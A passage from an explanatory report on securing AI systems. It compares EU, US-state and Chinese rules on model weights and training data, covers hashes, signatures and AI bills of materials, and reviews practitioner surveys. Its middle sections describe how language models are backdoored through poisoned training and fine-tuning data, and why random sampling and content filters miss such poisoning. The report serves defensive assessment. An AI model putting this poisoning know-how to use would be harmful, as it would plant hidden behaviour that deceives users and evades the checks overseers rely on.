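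The objective is wider than the measure, since someone can sabotage training without touching the data. The Dropout Attack, for example, manipulates the randomness in training, so inspecting the data would not reveal it. An assessor who wants to know who can change the training code should therefore cite the objective. The Code also mentions filtering and cleaning training data among its *safety* measures, but only as an example, which concerns data that teach a model undesirable behaviour.

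Another gap is that a model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because few thieves would steal a model worse than one they can get for free, but much less sense for poisoning, because a backdoor in a less capable model still harms its customers. The exemption removes the whole commitment, including the check for tampering. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the provider still needs adequate protection but no longer has the Code's list of what that might involve.

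Commitment 6 also stops applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights. If the developer of the screening firm's base model signed the Code and the model wasn't exempt, the developer should have protected the weights and checked the data before release. The commitment doesn't require the developer to make sure that the copy the firm downloads a year later is still the original.

### The security clause in three US state laws

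California, New York and Illinois each require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In nearly identical wording, they require the framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

In all three states, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The screening firm would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning such a model, because the threshold applies to the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use.

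California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject. The law has been in force since January 2026. It doesn't specify how strong the security practices must be, but a developer must follow any practice it publishes.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" in its framework how it "handles" each subject. That should make it harder to publish a page of general principles. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

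New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version in 2025 that required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group preferred this version because it gave the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law. A court could have used the word "reasonable", though vague, to find a company's security too weak. Under the final text, a weak practice appears to be lawful if the developer describes it in detail and follows it.

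**Illinois.** SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same verb as California's law, "approaches", and adds an annual independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on that later date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit duty.

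The audit could matter most for security, because all three states let developers redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity. Outside readers may find the section on weights mostly blacked out. The auditor in Illinois gets the unredacted version, must have no financial interest in the developer, and needs access to technical experts in frontier model safety. The developer then has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

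The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. If a developer's framework promises a yearly review of access to the weights and the developer carries it out, the auditor can confirm that it complied, even though the EU's Code expects a check every six months. The auditor may recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance, but the law sets no minimum standard of security for the auditor to apply.

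| Rule | Published practices | Required level of protection | Independent audit | Security duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(d) | Not in this provision | "Adequate" | No; the Code expects outside security reviews in some cases | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | None beyond the developer's own framework | No | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, in detail | None beyond the developer's own framework | No | 1 January 2027 |
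| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | None beyond the developer's own framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

The state laws are worded better than the Code in one respect, because they expressly include the *modification* of weights, while the Code's measures for stored weights mostly concern copying and access. The state laws would clearly cover an intruder replacing the finished weights with a tampered version. On the most natural reading, they would not cover poisoned data, because training is supposed to modify the weights and the developer authorised the training run, even if it would not have done so had it known about the poisoning.

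The laws don't define "unreleased". It is more sensibly read as "not published for download" than as "not yet on sale", so that the clause still covers a model customers can reach only through an interface. Under the second reading, the clause would stop applying on the day a company launched its model, just as more people started trying to steal it.

None of the three states requires a developer to report every theft of model weights. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a complete copy of a developer's best model and no one had yet been injured, the developer would normally have nothing to report under that part of the definition.

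### Why weights get this attention, and what secrecy can't do

A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights as it can a stolen password. Someone who abuses a model through its interface depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines, where none of these safeguards applies, and can train it further to remove its refusals. RAND, a US research institute, argues that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

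The weights also hold, in a few files, most of what the developer gained from spending on data, research and computing, and a thief can get it by copying them. This is a good argument for protecting the weights of a model that could help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, since one theft could cause harm for years and no regulator could recall the stolen copies.

It is a much weaker argument for putting weights first in every assessment, because secrecy gives no protection if someone corrupted the model before it was finished. Suppose an attacker poisons a large model's training data so that the model inserts a security flaw into any program it writes for a certain bank. If the developer then encrypts the weights, registers every copy and locks the data centre, the weights stay secret but the backdoor remains.

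The screening firm's base model is public, so nobody needs to steal it. The firm's main concern is whether the model contains a backdoor that favours certain applicants, and it can learn almost nothing about that from knowing that the developer encrypted the model before release. Publishing the weights also makes a poisoned model harder to recall, because the developer can't delete copies from its users' computers. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it in minutes.

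Safeguards against weight theft, such as multi-factor login and background checks, often make it harder to edit a dataset too, provided the developer applies them to the people and machines that handle training data. The state laws don't require this, and the Code's background checks cover people with possible access to the weights or to systems that manage that access. An engineer who prepares data, or a contractor's labeller, may have no access to the weights.

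### China's standards for training data

China's standards start nearer the beginning of the pipeline. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published three national standards for generative AI on 25 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Two of them deal entirely with data:

- **GB/T 45652** covers data for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of general data) and fine-tuning. Its Chinese text is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025).
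- **GB/T 45674**, or SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers annotation, including labelling.
- **GB/T 45654**, or SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), covers services as a whole, with chapters on training data, the model and security measures.

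The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 is voluntary in law, as the "T" (recommended) indicates. It mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports filing, registering and testing them. A company that needs to register a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation.

The standards define generative AI services as ones that generate text, images or other content for the public. A tool that only scores job applicants for employers would probably not count. A developer that only publishes weights for download isn't clearly providing such a service either. But the data standard would cover that developer if it also ran a public chatbot on the model.

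GB/T 45652 sets requirements for collecting, preprocessing and using data, and describes how a company or an outside assessor can evaluate whether the company meets them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, companies must attach metadata on where data came from, including web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations, and must raise timely alerts and respond when they detect a risk.

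The annotation standard has separate chapters on the platform or tools, the rules annotators follow, and the annotators. The chapter on annotators covers security training, task allocation and staff management. The screening firm hands this kind of work to its contractor, and hardly any European or American rule deals with it in such detail.

### The numbers behind the Chinese approach

The most concrete numbers come from a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, the forerunner of GB/T 45654. The introduction to CSET's translation counts more than 30 named risks and notes a clause on assessing the security of the supply chain for hardware. The document includes these criteria for training data:

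- A company must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
- People must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software must check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The document requires different people to label and review data within the same annotation task. Every label meant to make the model safer needs approval from at least one reviewer. The company only has to check a sample from each batch of labels that teach the model to do its job.

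The assessment methods in GB/T 45654 are in an annex marked as informative, meaning they are for reference. So before requiring a company to meet a number, an assessor should check whether that number appears in the main text or only in the annex.

### Forbidden content and tampered data

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standards use it both for keeping attackers from interfering with the data and for keeping certain content out of the model. In the 2024 draft of the training data standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, safety and security include protecting people from physical harm, preventing disinformation, and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET makes the same point about the draft annotation standard.

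A company can screen content well and still miss tampering. Suppose it trains a model on 10 million documents, and an attacker has planted 500 that contain a hidden trigger. A random sample of 4,000 documents would contain 0.2 planted ones on average, so most samples would contain none. The software check covers a million documents, of which about 50 would be planted. But if it looks for forbidden words and topics, and the planted documents are harmless-looking recipes or product reviews, all 50 will pass, and the company could report a 100% pass rate with the backdoor still in place.

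The limit of 5% per source has the same weakness. It rules out a website full of illegal material, but a respectable website that an attacker has quietly edited would easily meet it. The attacker may prefer such a site because the company is more likely to collect from it.

Other requirements help against both problems. If a company records the web address of every document and learns that someone has taken over a site, it can remove everything it collected there and retrain. A censor could use the same records to remove a source for political reasons. When different people label and review data, it is harder for one dishonest labeller to succeed, provided the reviewer sees the altered labels. But the 2024 rules require review of only a sample of labels like the screening firm's, which teach a model to do its job.

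A customer whose supplier claims to follow GB/T 45652 should ask for records of where the training data came from and a list of who can change it. The pass rate from a content check is much less useful unless the supplier can show that the check also looked for signs of poisoning.

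## Securing data, models and software that come from suppliers

The invented screening firm downloaded its base model, took its software libraries from public repositories and paid a contractor for its labels. It can't watch any of these suppliers at work, so it has to rely on evidence such as records of origin, hashes, signatures, lists of components and promises in contracts. Most of this evidence shows where a component came from, or that nobody has altered it since a certain date. It is much harder to find out whether the component was sound on that date, because an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by adding very little data to a training set.

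### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data poisoned. Researchers used to measure poisoning this way, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text.

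The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. They trained 72 models, with three runs of each combination.

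The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need more documents to attack a larger model, and a larger training set offers more places to hide them.

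The screening firm only fine-tunes, so a second set of experiments applies more closely to it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without the backdoor.

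250 documents may not be enough to corrupt every model in every way. The backdoors tested were simple, and a subtler one, such as favouring applicants from a certain school, might need more examples. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the further training that developers normally do before release. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and earlier studies of persistence were inconclusive. Souly and colleagues therefore demonstrated only one step of an attack, but that is enough to make diluting poisoned documents in a larger training set a poor defence.

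Other researchers had already studied the earlier step of getting the text into the dataset. In 2023 they showed that outsiders with few resources could do this to large collections of web data. An attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset still linked to, or edit a collaborative site shortly before it published a copy of its pages.

### What a random sample would find

Suppose an attacker poisons 250 of the screening firm's 200,000 applications, and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random. (The number 250 comes from the pretraining experiments, so it only illustrates the scale. It doesn't predict what this attacker would need.) Each poisoned record has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample and a 99.5% chance of escaping it. The chance that all 250 escape is approximately

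0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

The reviewer therefore has about a 29% chance of drawing no poisoned record at all. The chance of discovering the attack is lower than the remaining 71%, because the reviewer must also recognise a poisoned record when it comes up. If the reviewer recognises one in five, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 22%. To raise it to 95%, the firm would have to review about 12,000 records. If the poisoned records look entirely normal, as in a clean-label attack, the reviewer will not recognise them however many records the firm reviews.

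The reviewer's skill matters as much as the sample size, but firms are less likely to measure it. They can measure it by adding known bad records to the sample and counting how many the reviewer reports.

The firm also needs a rule for what to do when a reviewer finds a strange label. Correcting that label and moving on leaves the other 249 in place. It would be better to stop the next training run and examine everything from the same source, though the firm can only trace that data if it recorded the source.

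Neither ETSI's EN 304 223 nor Article 15 of the AI Act sets a sample size or a detection rate, but the firm could put both in its contract with the labelling contractor.

### Where data came from, and whether they changed

ETSI requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained the data, where it came from, and how the model uses it (provision 5.2.4-2). ETSI's stated reason is that people will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that the record include at least the source (such as the page's web address) and the date and time of collection.

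Suppose the developer of the firm's base model learns that an attacker controlled a careers website from 3 to 20 March. The developer searches its records and finds 400 pages that it collected from the site on 12 March. It can remove those pages and keep those it collected in January. It needs the recorded web addresses to know whether it has any pages from the site, and the dates to avoid discarding all of them.

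But the address and date can't show that the content changed. Suppose a dataset's curator listed one of these pages in January, when it held honest advice. The attacker rewrote the page in March, and the developer downloaded it a week later. The address is still the same and the date of collection is correct. If the curator had published a hash of the page in January, the developer could have checked the March download against it and found the change before training.

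The NSA's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance by US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies from May 2025, recommends that curators attach a hash to every item they list and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash when they download it. A corrected typing error changes the hash just as a deliberately inserted falsehood does, so a developer who discards every mismatch will lose a lot of harmless pages.

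Checking a hash also requires a trusted earlier version to compare with. As NSA points out, pages that a developer's own software collects from the open web have no such version, so hashing them on arrival reveals only later tampering. The guidance suggests checking whether sources agree instead, for instance by accepting a caption for an image only if it appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it can't help with job applications, because each one is supposed to be different.

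ETSI's requirement on public data doesn't apply to the 200,000 applications either, because they didn't come from public sources. For private data, provision 5.2.4-1.1 only recommends documenting the sources, including those of fine-tuning data and human feedback. The general duty to keep an audit trail for datasets may go further, but it doesn't clearly require the firm to know who labelled which record.

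The NSA guidance is more useful here. It recommends that someone cryptographically sign the original data, that each person who later changes the data sign the change, and that the organisation keep these signed records in a log that people can add to but not edit. If the contractor worked this way, every flipped label would have a labeller's signature. This wouldn't stop a dishonest labeller, but once the firm found one flipped label, it could pull all the data that person had changed. The guidance also recommends verifying the database's certificate before each training run and aborting the run if the check fails. An assessor can ask to see the most recent result.

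Two other pieces of advice in the guidance are weaker. The first is to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. NSA limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 counts as few, and a great deal of extra clean data made little difference in the experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later. The second is a rule of thumb for monitoring that a gradual change in a model's performance probably means the world has changed, and an abrupt one probably means an attack. This could reveal crude poisoning, but a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged, so there may be nothing to notice.

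No company has to follow the guidance. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others to review it.

### What hashes and signatures prove about a model

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of the ETSI standard requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. The screening firm can use these to check that its copy of the open-weight model is still the original, which the EU's code of practice doesn't guarantee. The firm computes the hash of its copy and compares it with the published one. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

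A matching hash doesn't prove who made the file. If the model and its hash are on the same web page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both, and the check will still pass. The firm should therefore get the hash from a separate source. For example, if it downloads the model from a hosting service, it can get the hash from the developer's own website.

A digital signature deals with this better. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that only the developer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The firm still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private key.

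Neither method shows that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Suppose someone plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and the developer then signs the trained weights. When the firm downloads them and checks the signature, it will be valid even though the file contains the backdoor. The check would fail if an intruder had swapped the weights after signing. Signatures are therefore a good defence against tampering in storage and delivery, but they don't protect against anything that happened before signing.

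The evidence also applies only until the firm first changes the model. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so the fine-tuned model has a new hash that the base model's developer has never seen. Converting the file to another format, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, also changes the hash. To link each version to the original, the firm needs to record the hashes of the starting model, the data used and the resulting model, along with the version of the training script. An assessor can then recompute the last hash from the weights in service and follow the records back to the downloaded model.

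ETSI's provision requires the developer to publish hashes but doesn't expressly require the recipient to check them, so an assessor who wants them checked has to cite the general duty to authenticate assets. The provision also doesn't protect the screening firm's customers if they only visit a website, because they never receive a model component to check.

### Bills of materials for AI

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a bill of materials, or list of components, for the products it covers. It is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a common software library, because a company with good lists can quickly identify which of its products contain that library.

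CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with partners in 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM for any software should contain. The SBOM should list all components, including the components of components, with each one's producer, version and hash. It should also distinguish information its author doesn't know from information its author is withholding. For AI, it has much the same gap as the Cyber Resilience Act's list. It need not include files that aren't code, and the guidance adds no elements for AI systems, so the screening firm could arguably omit the model weights and the training data.

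The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional elements for AI in May, in seven groups: the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance indicators. The table shows how the screening firm might fill in some of these elements.

| Element | The firm's entry | What a customer still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | Name and version of the open-weight model, fine-tuned by the firm | Whether anyone tampered with either training run |
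| Model hash | Hash of the weights now in service | Whether they contained a backdoor when the firm hashed them |
| Dataset provenance | Applications from past customers, labelled by the contractor | Which labeller changed which record |
| Dataset hash | Hash of the file used in the last retraining | Whether the file was already poisoned |
| System data flow | CVs in, rankings out, a connection to an email service | What the system may do in the mailbox |
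| Infrastructure | Libraries and hardware on the serving machines | Anything about the training cluster |

The list omits the training cluster because its infrastructure group covers what a company needs to deliver and run the system. A firm could therefore complete every element without mentioning the machines it used to train the model. The list includes the system's data flow and databases, so a retrieval store should appear, but system prompts have no separate element.

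Whoever writes the list should enter "unknown" as the hash of any model whose files they can't access. The screening firm's competitor would have to do this for the most important part of its product, because it sends each CV to another company's model. The entry is still useful, because the customer learns from it that the competitor can't detect a change in the model by checking the file.

The G7 list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects to adapt it as the technology changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. That seems right for the technical file, which has to describe third-party systems and the origin of the training data. The list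 would probably help less with Article 15, because describing a component doesn't make it resistant to attack.

A customer who asks for a bill of materials should also specify its format and version. According to CISA, the two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, which both people and software can read. Only recent versions have dedicated fields for models and datasets. A guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) requires at least SPDX 3.0.1 or CycloneDX 1.6. CISA expects a new bill of materials for every version or update of the software, so the screening firm would need at least four a year.

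The author can sign the list, which shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is complete. An assessor can check for missing entries by hashing a few files from the serving machines and looking for the hashes in the list.

As the G7 group acknowledges, a list doesn't secure the supply chain by itself. A company has to connect it to tools that search for known vulnerabilities. This works well for libraries, because public databases record their flaws by name and version. Records of poisoned datasets and backdoored models are much less developed. The list can show a company whether it used a poisoned dataset, but only after someone has reported the poisoning.

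### Asking a supplier to vouch for its data

The firm can't check most of this itself, so it might ask the supplier to vouch for it. The NSA guidance advises customers to "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from known compromised data. Because the certification covers only *known* compromised data, a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can sign it in good faith.

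The guidance also makes the better suggestion that suppliers describe how they filter their data and provide evidence that the filtering works, such as test results. The agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods, because filtering data at the scale of the web is still a research problem. But a result such as "We planted 1,000 bad documents and our filter removed 700" is still more useful to a customer than a certificate of cleanliness, even though it shows that the filter missed 30% of them.

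The guidance recommends caution before using a model whose developer offers no assurances about the training data. Many open-weight models come with little such information, so a small firm that followed the advice strictly might have few to choose from. The realistic alternative is to record that the information is missing, test the model for the behaviour that would do the most harm in the product, and limit what the system can do if the model misbehaves.

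### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

From December 2027, the AI Act will give the provider of a hiring tool a legal basis for asking its suppliers for help. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Parliament and Council added the words "AI model" in July 2026, which removed any doubt about whether a model was a component.

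The agreement doesn't transfer the provider's duties. If the contractor's staff flip labels and the screening tool starts rejecting older applicants, the authorities will hold the firm responsible for the system's security, though the firm may be able to claim damages from the contractor. Article 25(4) requires the two to agree on what the firm needs for compliance, but it doesn't itself require the contractor to secure anything, so the firm has to know what to ask for. It could ask for signed label changes, a list of everyone who can edit labels, and access for an assessor.

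Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. This is sensible, because a volunteer who publishes a library can't negotiate with every company that uses it. The provider can still use the library, but has to check it without any right to help.

The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. If the screening firm's base model is one, its developer must make a written agreement with the firm, even though the firm downloaded the model for free and the developer may never have heard of the firm. It is hard to see how this will work for a model with thousands of business users. The developer could publish standard terms that list the information it provides, and authorities might accept these as a written agreement, but an ordinary open-source licence that only grants permission and disclaims liability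 probably wouldn't be enough. Article 53 exempts developers of most open-source general-purpose models from a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on them. A developer with that exemption could still have to agree on supplying documentation under the written agreement rule.

The exemption is less clear for models built for a single task. Suppose the firm also uses a small open-source model that only extracts dates from CVs. The better reading is that this model is exempt, because lawmakers would have had no reason to exclude *general-purpose* models from the exemption if it didn't cover models at all. Someone could still argue otherwise, because the exemption lists "components" but not "AI models", while the main rule has listed both since the amendment.

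| Supplier | Written agreement required? | What the firm has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | Yes, for its service | Decide which checks and records it needs, and test the labels |
| Cloud company | Yes, for its service | Set and review its own access rights |
| Developer of the open-weight base model | Yes, if the model is general-purpose | Verify the download, and test for harmful behaviour |
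| Publisher of a small open-source model for one task | Probably not | The same, without a right to help |
| Maintainers of an open-source library | No | Track versions and known flaws |
| Seller of a finished dataset | Unclear, because the article doesn't mention data | Ask for records of origin and hashes before paying |

If a supplier refuses to sign, or offers terms too vague to be useful, the firm has to either get the evidence another way, such as by testing the component more thoroughly, or replace the component. If it can do neither, it may be unable to show that its system meets Article 15, and the supplier's refusal is no defence.

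## What practitioners think machine learning security covers

Most rules on AI security leave the firm to decide which attacks matter and which measures are enough, so the outcome depends on what its engineers and managers think security includes. If they believe that poisoning a model requires breaking into the cloud account, they can complete a risk assessment honestly without mentioning the contractor who labels the training data.

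Since at least 2020, researchers have asked practitioners what they think machine learning security covers. Most of the samples are small, and several of the studies predate today's language models. The studies are better evidence of which misunderstandings occur than of how common each one is.

### Fifteen interviews at small European companies

In the most detailed of these studies, published in 2022, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff. Each participant described a machine learning project, drew its pipeline on a shared digital whiteboard, and talked about possible threats. The interviewers waited until the end to present specific attacks and ask how they would apply to the project. This order helps separate the threats participants thought of themselves from those they discussed only when asked.

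Five of the 15 participants didn't mention ML-specific attacks until the interviewers did. Of the 14 who described their education, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had attended any on security.

All 13 participants who mentioned a defence named a conventional one, such as encryption or passwords, and eight also named an ML-specific one. They had often introduced the ML-specific defence for reasons other than security. Three participants, for example, had people checking the model's work, but not to stop attackers. A company that doesn't know a step protects it may remove the step to save money. If the screening firm stopped reviewing odd rankings by hand, it might record the change as an efficiency gain and never reconsider its security.

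Participants gave several reasons for not worrying about ML-specific attacks. Four of the 15 said someone else was responsible, such as a client or another team. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Nine believed that something they already had in place would work as a defence, though the researchers didn't test this.

One of the doubters worked in human resources and had "a hard time imagining" what an attacker might gain. Job applicants have an obvious motive, and some seem to have acted on it. A respondent to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey by an overlapping team (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), reported that users were spamming a system to improve their job search.

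### Where the two kinds of security blur

The first main finding of the interviews is that participants often mixed ML-specific attacks with conventional ones. When asked about membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training data, a participant who worked in healthcare replied that someone would first have to log in to the company's computer. But an attacker may only need to query the model and study its answers. Another participant thought that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data could arrive in an ordinary user upload.

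In both cases, the participant believed that a conventional barrier would stop an attack that doesn't have to cross it. A firm could therefore fail to meet its duties on poisoning or extraction while its staff sincerely report that they have dealt with them. An assessor will learn more by asking how an attack would work than by asking whether the firm is protected against it.

The study itself may have caused some of the confusion. One participant thought "backdoor" referred to malicious Python modules, while the researchers meant a hidden trigger in a neural network. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. The participant's answer was also sensible, since a malicious library is a real threat to a machine learning pipeline, and the AI Act's list of attacks omits it.

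Participants also distinguished ML-specific security from conventional security. They took the threat of break-ins for granted, but often doubted that anyone would carry out an ML-specific attack. They tended to mention copying a model through queries together with a breach of the company's code, but didn't link evasion or poisoning to any particular conventional threat.

Formal education was a poor guide to which participants understood the attacks. One had completed lectures on ML security but seemed to think that poisoning applied only to neural networks. Another reported no security training but correctly explained that someone could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and build a model from them. The copying that Anthropic later reported used the same basic method.

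### Whole workflows and single models

The second finding is more encouraging for anyone who writes or applies rules about whole systems. Academic research on ML security usually studies one model in isolation, but 11 of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence of steps. Six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines within one project, and five described the larger product around the model.

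Seeing the model as one step among many fits Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires the *system* to be secure. Engineers who think this way should find it natural to answer questions about data collection or the machines that serve the model.

But the interviewers had asked about the pipeline and given participants a whiteboard to draw it on, so the study may overstate how readily people think this way at work. A broad view also made it harder for some participants to name a threat. Someone can draw every component correctly without knowing how an attacker would reach any of them. One participant said that threats were "like everywhere", which may be true but doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard.

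Bieringer and colleagues conclude that regulation should formally allow for differences between applications and in what practitioners already know. It should also suit both engineers and non-technical readers, which standards could do by explaining the same matter at several levels of technical detail. For security tools, the researchers suggest either separate audits of ML-specific and conventional security or countermeasures that address both together.

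The study is evidence of what a reader might overlook in a rule that covers every component. It did not examine what any law or standard covers, so it is not evidence that a particular rule omits a component.

The interviews are also a narrow sample. Two large multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, and 14 of the 15 participants were men. No new topics came up after the first eight interviews, which suggests that the study captured most of the views within this group, but the proportion who doubted attackers' motives, seven of 15, can't be generalized to all practitioners. The date of the interviews is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 2019 but cites the COVID-19 pandemic as the reason they were held remotely.

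### Earlier, larger and later studies

The earliest study of this kind, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), drew on interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. One of the most recent, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), combined a survey of professionals with exercises for students.

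| Study | Participants | Method | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them with over 1,000 staff | Interviews | No start-ups; 22 organisations in security-sensitive fields |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at small European companies | Interviews and drawings | Small sample; mostly men |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people in at least 26 countries | Anonymous questionnaire | Unpaid volunteers; self-reported knowledge and incidents |
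| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals and 15 students | Online survey; practical exercises | Very small samples; some professionals recruited at a 2023 conference |

In the Microsoft interviews, only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but they put most of their effort into conventional security. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and considered attacks on models "futuristic".

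The organisations also trusted their suppliers heavily. Kumar and colleagues asked each to choose the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and none chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies, although 26 of the 28 built their systems with other people's frameworks or online services. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted adversarial attacks. One customer of a machine learning service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. An assessor who hears the same today should ask what the provider has committed to in the contract.

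Two later papers report that a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness of security and privacy threats. They disagree on the number of participants, which Grosse and colleagues give as 83 and Kakkad and colleagues as 72. In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to ML-specific attacks and related tools as a key obstacle.

The survey of 139 practitioners helps show whether the emphasis on conventional security is a mistake. Before mentioning any specific attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. The answers included 35 references to conventional security, 21 to ML-specific security and 52 to data. The references to data were often so vague that they could have meant theft, poisoning or poor quality.

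The incidents that respondents had seen partly justify this order. About 17% reported that someone had got round one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described what the researchers classed as an ML-specific attack (three cases of evasion and two of poisoning). Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused deliberately. Others described data breaches, or criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. But a break-in usually leaves more traces than a well-made backdoor, so reported incidents probably understate the share of attacks that are ML-specific.

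One of the two poisoning cases closely resembles the screening firm's problem with its contractor. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Yet respondents' most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that no outsider could reach their training data. That reasoning can be sound for strangers on the internet, but it overlooks people whose jobs require access.

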